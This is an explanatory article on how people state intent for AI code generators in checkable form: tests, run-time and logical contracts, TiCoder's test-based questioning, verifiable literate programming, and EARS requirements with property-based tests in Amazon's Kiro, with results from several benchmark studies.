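# Machine-checkable ways to tell AI systems what software and hardware should do

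## What it means to state intent in a form a machine can check

A specification states what a system must do, not how the system does it. For most of the history of software, people wrote specifications in ordinary language for other people to read, and programmers turned them into code. Large language models now do much of that coding, returning a program when a person types a description. Some people accept the program with little or no reading, a practice that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in 2025. They rely almost entirely on the description to get the program right. Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code*, a workshop report for the Computing Research Association, call natural language a "lossy medium" for intent, because unstated constraints disappear without a trace as intent becomes words and then code. They see the bottleneck in software development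 moving from writing code to specifying it.

The alternative is to write at least part of the description in a form that a program can check. A specification is formal when a program can decide whether a given behaviour satisfies it. That program is called a verifier, and it can be anything from a simple test script to an elaborate proof checker. Intent is what the person wants, whether or not it is written down, and the verifier has no access to it.

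Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, an article from Microsoft Research, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and illustrates it with a one-line request: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. On the list [1,2,3,2,4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1,2,3,4]. Another throws out every number that occurs more than once and gives [1,3,4]. A model typically answers with something like this:

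```python
def remove_duplicates(xs):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))
```

The function uses the numbers as keys of a dictionary, which can hold each key only once, and so it returns [1,2,3,4]. It runs, it looks like the work of a competent programmer, and for a user who had the second reading in mind it is wrong. Two lines about the input `xs` and the result `out` settle the matter in that user's favour:

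```python
assert all(xs.count(v) == 1 for v in out)
assert all(v in out for v in xs if xs.count(v) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The model's answer fails because it includes 2. The second line requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the result, which stops a program from passing by returning an empty list. Together the lines form a postcondition, which states what must be true of a function's result. A precondition states what must be true before the function runs, such as the input being a list of integers. An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step or for every state of a data structure. A contract is the whole set of such conditions on a function or module. A user who wanted the first reading would write different lines, and would probably notice while writing them that there was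 a choice to make.

### Four kinds of formal statement

Lahiri sorts formal statements into four kinds. The simplest is the test, which pairs an input with its expected output. For example, `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])` should return `[1,3,4]`. A test runner runs the program and compares its output with the expected one. This one test can distinguish the two readings, and anyone who can read a list can write it, but it doesn't cover other inputs, such as `[5,5]`. A property-based test states a general rule and checks it on many generated inputs, though still only finitely many.

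Run-time contracts are preconditions, postconditions and invariants written in the programming language itself, like the two assertions above. The computer evaluates them each time the program runs, including in production if the developer leaves them switched on, so they check the program on every input it receives. They slow the program somewhat, and they catch an error only after it has occurred.

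Logical contracts look similar but permit more, including statements about all integers at once, recursive definitions, and variables that exist only for the proof. Programmers write them in languages built for verification, such as Dafny, F* or Verus, and a verifier examines the program without running it. Usually the verifier turns the program and contract into logical constraints and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such constraints can all hold at once. The constraints describe an input that meets the precondition but leads to a result that breaks the postcondition. If they cannot all hold, no such input exists, so the contract holds for every input. To verify a loop that builds `out` one number at a time, somebody must also supply an invariant, here that after *i* steps `out` holds exactly those of the first *i* numbers that occur once in `xs`. The alternative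 is a proof assistant such as Lean, where a person or a model writes the proof and a small program checks each step. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) worked with both in *SWE-Proof* and report that the solver is faster but offers no recourse when it runs out of time.

Domain-specific languages, which are notations for one narrow class of problem, are at the far end. Their specifications are detailed enough for a verified compiler to generate the program from them. Such a compiler comes with a proof that its output matches its input. Lahiri's example is 3D, a language for describing binary message formats. A tool produces C parsers from these descriptions. SQL, the database language, is a similar and more familiar case. The two readings of "remove duplicates" are two different queries in SQL, but ordinary database engines don't come with such a proof.

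Lahiri's list omits types, which are weak logical contracts. A signature that specifies that the function takes and returns a list of integers rules out returning text, and a type checker can confirm this without running the code. But both readings of the request have the same type, so the signature cannot distinguish them. Lahiri regards the four kinds on the list as complementary, since tests can expose a bad postcondition and a postcondition can guide the search for invariants.

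Most of these ideas are decades old. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, adapting Robert Floyd's earlier work on flowcharts, wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before a program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. (The claim leaves open whether Q finishes.) Hoare's 2003 retrospective, *Assertions*, held that strong enough conditions give programmers on each side of an interface everything they need to know about the other side, even before anyone has written the code. Bertrand Meyer built this idea into the Eiffel language in the 1980s as "design by contract": the caller must meet the precondition, the function must then meet the postcondition, and a failed check shows which of them is at fault. Edsger Dijkstra's essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* criticized people who saw the care that formal notation demands as a defect of programming.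 His main argument was that legitimate manipulations of a formal text need obey only a few simple rules, and that this excludes a great deal of nonsense. The blog post *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* quotes this argument but disputes his conclusion. People now do program in prose, despite his objections, but a narrower form of his argument survives, because an instruction like "remove duplicates" has two meanings however clever its reader is.

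### Sound, complete and faithful specifications

A program can pass its verifier and still be wrong, because the specification is wrong. This happens in several ways.

A sound specification accepts every correct implementation. Someone might add to the contract above that the result must be shorter than the input, since the function removes elements. This would make the specification unsound, because [1,3,4] contains no duplicates, and a correct program that returns it unchanged would fail the check.

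A complete specification rejects every incorrect implementation of the functions it describes. Lahiri gives the example of a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required that every element of the result occur in both inputs and that the result contain no repeats. A correct program meets both requirements, but so does a program that always returns an empty list. The specification can be fixed by requiring that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both inputs. Expert reviewers had labelled the original "strong", and the flaw was found only by an automated measure of specification quality.

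The two assertions about duplicates also allow a wrong result. Given [1,2,3,2,4], they accept [1,1,3,4], because 1 occurs exactly once in the input. A third assertion requiring the members of `out` to be distinct would rule this out. The result [4,3,1] would still pass, which is a fault only if the user cares about order, and the request didn't mention order.

Ma and colleagues add the property of faithfulness, which means that a specification covers all the behaviour the request asks for. This matters when a request involves more than one function. Suppose the request is "remove duplicates from the mailing list, both when someone imports a file and when someone types in an address". A contract on the import function may be sound and complete for that function but leave typed-in addresses unconstrained, so a program could satisfy the contract without removing duplicates that people type in.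 Completeness concerns only the functions the specification describes, so tightening the import contract would not reveal the omission.

All of these properties compare a specification with intent, and for intent, as Lahiri points out, the only authority is the user.

### Expressiveness, human effort and checkability

Ways of stating intent differ in how much they can express, how much work they take, and how strongly a verifier can check the result. Prose can express a great deal and takes very little work, but a verifier cannot check a result against it.

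| | What it can express | What the person must do | What a passed check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Anything | Describe the wish | Nothing; there is no check |
| Tests | Behaviour on chosen inputs | Work out a few right answers | Those inputs |
| Run-time contracts | Any condition the program can compute as it runs | State the general rule | The runs so far |
| Logical contracts | Also conditions over infinitely many values | State the rule, often with invariants or a proof | Every input the precondition allows |
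| Domain-specific languages | One class of problem | Learn the notation and describe the case fully | The generated program, on every input |

Better tools cannot eliminate the trade-off between these quantities, because no procedure can decide every question about the behaviour of every program on all inputs. If a language lets people ask such questions, the verifier will be unable to answer some of them alone, and somebody will have to do the extra work of supplying an invariant or a proof. Checking only finitely many inputs avoids that work but weakens the guarantee. Restricting the language, as 3D does, preserves both the automation and the guarantee, but prevents people from expressing most of what they might want to say.

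Even a rich contract on inputs and results cannot express some intents, such as the wish for a tidier codebase. Ma and colleagues tried to build verified versions of 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects. None of the verifiers they tried worked for 22 of the tasks, because the change did not affect anything that a precondition or postcondition can check. Most of these 22 tasks only renamed or moved code.

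Language models can write tests, contracts and proofs, which reduces the effort in the third column, though not evenly. Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof, because the checker has verified it, but someone still has to read the contract that the proof is about and confirm that it matches what was wanted.

### What loose descriptions cost

This effort would be unnecessary if models could recover the intended meaning from loose prose. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) measured how often they fail to. The team had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions in two standard sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (974), in three defective ways: ambiguous (more than one plausible reading), incomplete (a necessary detail missing) and contradictory (conflicting demands). Five researchers read every rewrite. They judged 85% of them natural and found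 the intended defect in 93%, and the team corrected the rest by hand. Seven models then wrote programs from the original and rewritten descriptions, and the team checked the programs with the original tests.

The score is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's first program passes the tests. On HumanEval, GPT-4's score fell from 73.8% with the original descriptions to 45.1% with incomplete ones, 34.8% with ambiguous ones and 6.7% with contradictory ones. Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest model on the original descriptions, fell from 86.0% to 61.1%, 56.1% and 8.5%. The programs seldom crashed. With ambiguous descriptions, 99% of GPT-4's programs still ran, but about 65% ran and gave at least one wrong answer, compared with 24% with the original descriptions. When asked, the models also couldn't reliably tell a clear description from a defective one. The best scored 0.47 on a scale where 0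 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The figures for contradictory rewrites overstate the problem. One rewrite first specifies the *n* smallest items of a dataset, then only one item; another changes a greatest-common-divisor function so that it takes and returns text. No program could follow such instructions and also pass the original tests. Some of the incomplete and ambiguous rewrites drop the function's name and signature, which tests normally rely on, so mismatched interfaces may also cause part of those losses. The drops of 20 to 40 points for missing or vague information are closer to what an ordinary user might see, but are probably still somewhat high.

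Newer models did no better on the same material. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) reran the rewritten MBPP tasks, 378 of them with fuller tests, on three later models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79.7% of the originals at the first attempt, 44.0% of the ambiguous versions and 39.1% of the incomplete ones. They also tested whether asking a model repeatedly would reveal an unclear request, because the model would produce different programs. For 59.8% of the ambiguous tasks, however, ten programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved identically on every test input. Across the three models and three kinds of defect, all ten programs behaved in the same wrong way on between 23% and 55% of the rewritten tasks. One unaltered MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs returned the largest number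 every time, but the tests required the largest integer.

Worked examples seem to limit the damage from an incomplete description. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of deleting a single constraint from each description, such as "in ascending order" from a sorting task. On HumanEval, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, none of the ten models tested lost more than 4. The paper's explanation is that LiveCodeBench problems include sample inputs and outputs, which often carry the deleted constraint. Such samples are effectively tests, so the result favours the kind of formal statement that takes the least effort to write. But the explanation is incomplete, because HumanEval descriptions contain examples too, and the models solved far fewer of the LiveCodeBench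 problems to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

Writing a longer prompt helps only up to a point. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the standing instructions that developers give a model inside an application for explaining code, advising travellers or describing products. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each task and built prompts that each stated ten of them, varying the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. A script or a model then checked the outputs against all 20 requirements, stated or not. The models' judgments matched people's 95.6% of the time.

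Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. In 41.1% of cases, models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were much better at guessing format requirements (70.7%) than requirements that apply only under some condition (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, the rate at which a requirement was met was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% if the requirement was unstated. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim, with no change to the prompt. However, models also met requirements less often when the prompt stated many of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it stood alone, but with 19 requirements together GPT-4o managed 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B 79.7%. These are older models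 and most of their outputs were prose, so the exact figures will not carry over to current coding systems, but the design of the experiment does. Yang and colleagues could detect the losses because each requirement had a checker that worked whether or not the prompt mentioned it.

The other remedy is to ask the user what they meant. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini, which asked a clarifying question whenever its sample programs disagreed. A second model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the pass rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still 24.5 points below the score on the original descriptions. The model asked no question when the samples agreed on a wrong reading. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped build, also uses disagreement among candidate programs, but it asks the user to approve or reject a concrete test.

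## Asking the user about the program's behaviour

People who would never write a postcondition can usually tell whether a particular result is what they wanted. TiCoder relies on this by showing users tests. A newer system, verifiable literate programming, shows them an English translation of the generated program. Users of both systems answer questions instead of writing formal text, and some of their answers become tests or assertions that a verifier can check.

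### TiCoder

TiCoder dates from 2022, soon after OpenAI's Codex had shown that a language model could write a plausible function from a one-line description. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury et al., 2022) took its central idea from programming by example, in which software infers a small program from a few inputs and outputs that the user provides. Usually several programs fit the examples. Some earlier tools, because they worked in small, specialised languages, could compute a new input on which those programs differed and ask the user about it. No comparable method existed for ordinary Python, so TiCoder had a language model propose tests and then ran them to see which were useful.

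In TiCoder, the user starts with a description and the function's name and parameters. The model writes many candidate programs and, separately, many candidate tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and counts how many candidates pass and how many fail. The test's score is the smaller count divided by the larger, so a test that splits the candidates in half scores 1 and a test on which they all agree scores 0. The user sees the highest-scoring test and answers yes, no or undefined. After a yes, TiCoder drops the candidates that fail the test, and after a no it drops those that pass. An even split is best because either answer then removes half the candidates. "Undefined" is for inputs on which the function has no right answer, such as -4 for a square root function, and removes no candidates. After a few rounds, the user receives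 the remaining programs and the approved tests.

Lahiri illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists" and two tests. One test expects [2,3] from the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4]. The other expects [2,2] from [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. Suppose the model has written five candidates:

| Candidate | Method | Result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
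| A | Keep every item of the first list that occurs in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| B | Pair off equal items, one from each list | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| C | Keep one copy of each shared item, in order of appearance | [2,3] | [2] |
| D | Keep one copy of each shared item, sorted | [2,3] | [2] |
| E | Compare the lists position by position | [] | [2] |

Four candidates pass the [2,3] test and one fails, for a score of 1/4. Two pass the [2,2] test and three fail, for a score of 2/3, so TiCoder asks about [2,2] first. A yes would leave two candidates (A and B), a no would leave three (C, D and E), and "undefined" would leave all five. The user in Lahiri's example wants each shared number once and answers no. E's method is wrong, but E remains because it happens to give [2]. TiCoder then asks about [2,3], and the user answers yes, which eliminates E and leaves C and D.

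Given the lists [3,1] and [1,3], C still returns [3,1] while D returns [1,3]. A user who doesn't care about order has no good answer to a test that expects [3,1]. Answering yes would make the specification unsound by rejecting D, which is also correct, and answering no would reject C for no reason. Answering "undefined" does the least harm, though that answer is meant for something else.

One weakness of TiCoder is that it keeps only the tests users approve. In this example, the user is left with the [2,3] test, which A and B also pass. The user decided how to handle repeated numbers by rejecting a test, so no saved test will enforce that decision if a model later rewrites the function. A second version of TiCoder avoids this by asking users who reject a test to type the right output. Here they would type [2], and TiCoder would add the corrected test to the set.

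### How well people answer

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried both versions on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks. Each task had five programs, one correct and four buggy ones from GPT-3.5, and the participant had to decide which of the programs shown, if any, was correct. On one task, participants saw all five programs straight away. On another, they first judged two tests as pass or fail, and on a third, they first filled in the expected outputs of two tests. In these two conditions, TiCoder removed the programs that conflicted with their answers.

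Participants judged correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder, 84% with pass-or-fail questions and 64% when they had to supply outputs. Only the rise to 84% was statistically significant. Self-reported cognitive load, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 45 to 28 with pass-or-fail questions and to 30 when participants supplied outputs. Average times were 328 seconds without TiCoder, 284 with pass-or-fail questions and 254 when participants supplied outputs, but these differences were not significant.

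The experimenters picked tests that each ruled out one or two wrong programs, so a participant who answered correctly had three or four programs left to examine. That improves the odds of a lucky guess from about one in five to one in three or four, which is too little to explain a doubling. But picking the tests this way also guaranteed that every question could rule out a wrong program, which nobody can guarantee in ordinary use.

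People found it much easier to recognise a right output than to produce one. In one task, they had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1,2,4,6], everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had proposed it. On another task, everyone rejected both proposed outputs, which were wrong, but the errors were fairly blatant. Mistakes matter because a wrong answer removes every correct program from the list of candidates. A separate experiment with 86 programmers tested whether people can tell right specifications from wrong ones.

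### What the answers are worth

To test TiCoder on hundreds of tasks, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the person with the benchmark's reference solution, whose answers are always correct. Each model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per task. The table gives pass@1 on MBPP with yes-or-no answers. The last column gives the share of tasks for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct.

| Model | No questions | One answer | Five answers | A correct program among the 100 |
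|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9% | 28.6% | 53.7% | 69.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.2% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 69.8% | 80.7% | 83.1% | 86.9% |

TiCoder chooses among programs but doesn't repair them, so the last column is the upper limit on its results. With GPT-4-turbo, it nearly reaches that limit after five answers. Most of the benefit comes from the first question, which suits users who don't want to answer many. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 46 points after five questions, but the figures in its results table give an average of about 33, even for the version in which the user supplies outputs. In that version, the GPT-4 models gain between 16 and 22 points.

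A user who already has tests in mind could paste them into the prompt. Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-32k on HumanEval. Its pass@1 was 60.7% with no tests, 65.3% with one test in the prompt and 70.4% with all of them. One yes-or-no question from TiCoder brought it to 76.1%. On MBPP the gap was much smaller, with 81.6% for one TiCoder question and 80.9% for all the tests in the prompt. A model can still write a program that fails a test in its prompt, but TiCoder runs the test and discards programs that fail it.

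Some questions don't eliminate any candidates. For one MBPP task about the zeros in a list, the top-ranked test used an empty list as input. Of 80 distinct candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the score, so the test got 8/11, the highest score of any test. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the simulated user answered "undefined" and all 80 candidates remained.

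### When the candidates agree

Choosing questions by where candidate programs disagree works only if the programs do disagree. On about 60% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks that Richter and Papadakis used, ten programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no disagreement, and using 25 programs lowered the share only to 52.6%. In such cases, a TiCoder user could still notice a wrong output in a test, but every test would score 0, so the ranking would not help the user choose which test to check.

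Sampling more programs helps slowly and is expensive. Running the 378 MBPP tasks through Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $13 with ten programs per task. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes 300 identical programs to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred further programs would behave differently, which would cost over $391, or roughly a dollar for each beginner's exercise. Longer programs are more expensive to write and run, and a test of a large application may need a database or a network connection, so nobody can judge it at a glance.

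Disagreement between candidate programs can also lead to the wrong question. This happened when Richter and Papadakis simulated clarifying questions using the method of a system called ClarifyGPT. GPT-4.1-mini settled on a single wrong program for 23.0% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks before any question, and for 37.3% after one question and answer. If two wrong programs differ in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists, and the answer makes the model more consistent without correcting the main misunderstanding.

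In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), the model first lists the points that the request leaves open, such as whether counting starts at 0 or 1. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only there, then runs them to look for an input on which their results differ. The user picks one of the two results, and the input and chosen result become a test for any program the model writes afterwards. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, also asks its users two-option questions.

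Mitsui tried this on 40 tasks, each with one planted open decision. Two models each found a separating input for 92.5% of the decisions, and the final record identified the intended reading for 85% and 90%. Ordinary generated tests did far worse, as 42.7% of 600 test suites from three models contained no test that distinguished the two readings. Mitsui did not run TiCoder on the same tasks, so the size of any advantage over it is unknown. Models also list open points too readily, which makes extra work for people. When Mitsui asked for reviews of the requirement, all 30 named the planted decision, but the median review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that decision.

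A filter could remove some of the pointless questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes one that generates three programs for each of a question's two possible answers and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. The question reaches the user only if the two answers lead to different behaviour.

An approved example still covers only one input. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, Socrates, that asks about whole classes of inputs instead. It might ask what a program should return when a table contains several rows for the same user: one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. The situation is a precondition and each option is a postcondition, although the user sees only English. Socrates derives these conditions by logically analysing the candidate programs and uses a language model only to word them.

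On 157 tasks with tables, JSON data (a common text format for nested records) and images, Socrates always found the intended program. Older tools, which compared candidates on a fixed set of inputs, found it for 76% to 86% of the tasks. Most of their failures were programs that matched the intended one on every input in the set but differed on others. Eighteen computer science students also answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of the questions that asked for an output, which agrees with the TiCoder study. Socrates' perfect score depends on two conditions that general Python does not meet. The candidates came from small languages that a solver can analyse, and they always included the intended program.

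### Verifiable literate programming

Tests show the user what a program does on only a few inputs. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to show the user the program itself, in English. The title refers to Donald Knuth's literate programming of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote explanations for human readers and wove the code into them. Yuan and colleagues instead derive the explanation from the code.

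They first checked whether such a text would reveal the errors that matter. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote programs for the 148 tasks of BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of Python problems that draw on many software libraries. Two experienced programmers examined 203 of Claude's bugs and 191 of DeepSeek's, and judged that a reader could recognise 169 (83%) and 156 (82%) of them from the English text alone. For most of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough. Nearly all the other bugs concerned details of Python and its libraries, such as the meaning of a function's arguments.

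Underspecified prompts caused between 43.6% and 46.7% of the visible bugs, or a little over a third of all bugs. The model might drop records that the user wanted to keep, or return a default value where the user expected an error message. Some of these "bugs" reflect the benchmark's requirements more than users' needs. For example, one task asks for a log of deleted files without specifying how to write it, but the hidden test fails any program that doesn't use Python's own logging module.

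The system translates Python code mostly by breaking it into its grammatical parts and applying a fixed rule to each. A loop might become a sentence that starts "For each document in document_collection" and then describes how the program extracts the document's keywords and adds them to a list. The English follows a strict grammar that allows only one way to parse each sentence, and formulas stay as formulas. Rules alone cannot produce readable text for calls to library functions, so a language model writes a short verb phrase for each call, while the rules supply the inputs, the destination of the result and the surrounding conditions. A badly chosen phrase could hide a bug, and Yuan and colleagues did not separately measure how faithful the text is to the code.

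Reading all of this text would be tedious, so a model looks for suspicious lines. It divides the request into single requirements and links each one to the lines that seem to carry it out. If a requirement has no linked line, a step may be missing, and any leftover lines may be unwanted. The model also compares the linked pairs. Suppose the request is to combine two scores and the linked line contains (A + B) / 2. The request never mentioned an average, so the system highlights the line and asks which formula the user intends. The user can accept a suggested change, keep the line or explain what they meant. The system then revises the Python, translates it again and repeats the comparison. Removing the links lowered GPT-5.4's pass@1 on BigCodeBench-Hard from 91.9% to 72.3%.

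The last step is a formal check of assertions that the model writes alongside the code, for instance that a sorting function's output is in order and contains the same elements as its input. The user first reads the assertions in English and confirms or corrects them. CrossHair, used here as a bounded model checker, then searches for an input that violates them by treating the inputs as unknowns and exploring every path through the program up to a fixed limit. If it finds such an input, the model receives it and repairs the program. A pass covers far more inputs than a set of tests could, but it isn't a proof, because a violation may lie beyond the limit. CrossHair checks only the assertions. A language model checks the library calls, and only the user checks the other lines, by reading them.

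### Results and time spent

Yuan and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks and on QuantCodeEval, which asks for programs that reproduce trading strategies from 30 finance papers. A language model with access to the reference solution played the user and could answer only the questions it received. Depending on the model and benchmark, pass@1 started between 28.7% and 73.2% and ended between 65.4% and 93.5%. On the finance tasks, fixing some errors required knowledge the models lacked, such as how to keep a strategy from using future data. In other cases, the simulated user gave the right correction but the model failed to carry it out.

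On BigCodeBench the system scored well above TiCoder with both models. Yuan and colleagues argue that tests suit such tasks poorly, because a data-analysis program often outputs a statistic that nobody can verify by eye. That is plausible, but the comparison put TiCoder at a disadvantage. TiCoder had five candidate programs and five tests per task, whereas the 2024 benchmark gave it 100 programs and 50 tests. With five programs there is often no correct one to select, and TiCoder cannot repair incorrect ones.

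The number of questions varied widely by model and task. With GPT-5.4, users faced an average of 8.8 questions per BigCodeBench task and 86 per finance task, or about one for every four lines of code. With DeepSeek, the averages were 2.9 and 11.6. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code. At the lower rate, nearly 40 of 86 questions would make no difference.

Eight people, half of them with little programming experience, also tried the system on eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had initially failed. They also used TiCoder, ClarifyGPT and PInG, which has users edit comments placed throughout the code. Two people did each task with each method. Verifiable literate programming slowed people down on short tasks. On the finance tasks and some of the longer BigCodeBench tasks, the methods that were faster than it produced fewer correct programs, and those that were about as accurate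 took longer. Participants rated it best for finding problems and for understanding the code, and less laborious than TiCoder or PInG. With 16 trials per method, small differences between the methods could easily be due to chance.

### Simulated users

Most of these figures come from simulated users. TiCoder's simulated user never makes a mistake, so Fakhoury and colleagues call their benchmark results an upper bound. Yuan and colleagues tried to validate their simulator by having three people score the correctness of its answers and those of human participants. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.69 between the simulator and the participants, and 0.72 among the participants. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not their content, so the simulator might still have steered the program differently from a person.

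Simulated users can look real and still give a misleading picture of how well an AI agent performs. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, which is statistically no different from guessing. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes, using participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who asked AI agents for help with retail orders. Simulated users made the agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. This second comparison is more relevant here because pass@1 is also an outcome, although retail orders are very different from Python.

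## Structured English requirements in Amazon's Kiro

Kiro, a code editor that Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched in July 2025, has an agent that turns the user's request into a list of requirements. The user can correct these before any code exists, whereas TiCoder and verifiable literate programming question the user after a model has written some code. The requirements are in English, but each sentence follows one of a few fixed patterns, so a model can turn it into a test or a logical formula with less guesswork than ordinary prose would need.

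### EARS, Kiro and Spec Kit

The patterns belong to the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce published in 2009. An EARS requirement consists of the name of a system and something the system shall do, usually after a condition. A keyword marks the kind of condition. For an online shop, the requirements might look like this:

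| Keyword | Kind of condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applies always | THE shop SHALL show prices in euros |
| WHEN | An event | WHEN a customer cancels an order, THE shop SHALL refund the payment |
| WHILE | A lasting state | WHILE a sale is on, THE shop SHALL show the old price next to the new one |
| IF … THEN | Something unwanted | IF the bank declines a card, THEN THE shop SHALL ask for another |
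| WHERE | An optional feature | WHERE a product comes in several colours, THE shop SHALL show a picture of each |

An EARS sentence is still informal. "WHEN a customer uploads a large file, THE shop SHALL respond quickly" follows the pattern, but no program could check it because "large" and "quickly" are undefined. The pattern helps by separating the condition from the response, which correspond to the two halves of an "if … then" statement in logic. Researchers also use EARS sentences as contracts inside code outlines, and one experiment compares them with formal specifications on issues from real repositories.

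According to Kiro's *Specs*, Kiro produces three files for each feature, covering requirements, design and tasks. The requirements file contains short user stories, such as a property owner wanting to delete a property, each with acceptance criteria in EARS. The design file covers topics such as architecture, data and error handling. The task list breaks the work into steps that refer to numbered requirements, and the agent then writes the code one task at a time. Users normally review each file before the agent moves on. In Quick Plan mode, which AWS added in May 2026, Kiro asks questions at the start, then generates everything without pausing for approval.

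Writing such documents before the code is called spec-driven development. GitHub's Spec Kit, one of the most widely used tools for it, supplies commands and templates for the developer's existing coding agent. The developer writes a "constitution" of principles for the whole project, and for each change the agent fills in a specification, a plan and a task list. The templates include checklists for problems such as open questions and breaches of the constitution. But Böckeler (2025) points out in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* that a model decides whether to tick the boxes, so nothing guarantees that the agent follows the checklists. A Spec Kit specification is prose, however detailed, so no program can decide whether the finished code meets it.

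Such prose can still be precise enough to build from. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, had a model write specifications for 72 finished pieces of work at Meta, using the code and the developer's conversation with a coding agent. A second agent then rebuilt each piece from the specification alone. The rebuilt code averaged 5.06 out of 6, and 5.74 after the model revised the specifications. Half of the score came from tests and the rest from models' judgements. In one case, code built from the developer's own summary of the change scored 0.5, while code built from the model's specification scored 6. The specification gave exact rules that the summary lacked, such as separate codes for a failed read and a failed deletion. However, the model wrote these specifications from finished code, which somebody starting a project doesn't have.

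### Turning requirements into tests

In November 2025, AWS added a way to check code against the requirements. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses a simulated road crossing as its example. One requirement is that two directions must never have a green light at once. Kiro restates this as a property: for any sequence of operations, such as changing a signal or switching on emergency mode, at most one direction is green at every point. A model then writes a property-based test for Hypothesis, a Python testing library. In simplified form, the test looks like this:

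```python
@given(operations=lists(signal_operations))
def test_at_most_one_green(operations):
    crossing = Crossing()
    for op in operations:
        crossing.apply(op)
        assert crossing.count_green() <= 1
```

The model also writes `signal_operations`, a generator that produces random operations. Hypothesis uses it to build 100 sequences and runs the test on each. If a sequence produces two green lights, Hypothesis shrinks it by removing operations and simplifying values for as long as the test still fails. The post also describes a faulty function for merging two search trees. Shrinking reduced a large failing input to two trees that each contained only a 0, which made it obvious that the function mishandled duplicates.

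When a test fails, the error may be in the code, the test, or the requirement behind the test. Kiro can fix the code on its own or ask the user which of the three to change.

Passing the test does not prove that the property holds for "any sequence", because a sequence that Hypothesis never tried may still fail. Kiro's documentation, *Correctness with Property-based tests*, calls a passing test "evidence of correctness, not a proof". The strength of that evidence depends on the generator. The post prints three of the generated inputs for the crossing, and none of them contains an instruction to turn a light green. Others presumably do, but a generator that rarely produced such instructions could let a dangerous crossing pass. The property is also too weak on its own, because a crossing where every light stays red forever satisfies it. The specification therefore needs another requirement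 that makes the lights change.

Another risk is that the same model usually writes the requirements, the code and the tests. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) warn in their field study, *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, that one misunderstanding can then spread to all three. A test based on a misread requirement will pass on code based on the same misreading. Some requirements, such as those that depend heavily on outside services, don't suit this kind of test. Kiro also treats the tests as optional by default, so an agent can finish a feature without running any of them.

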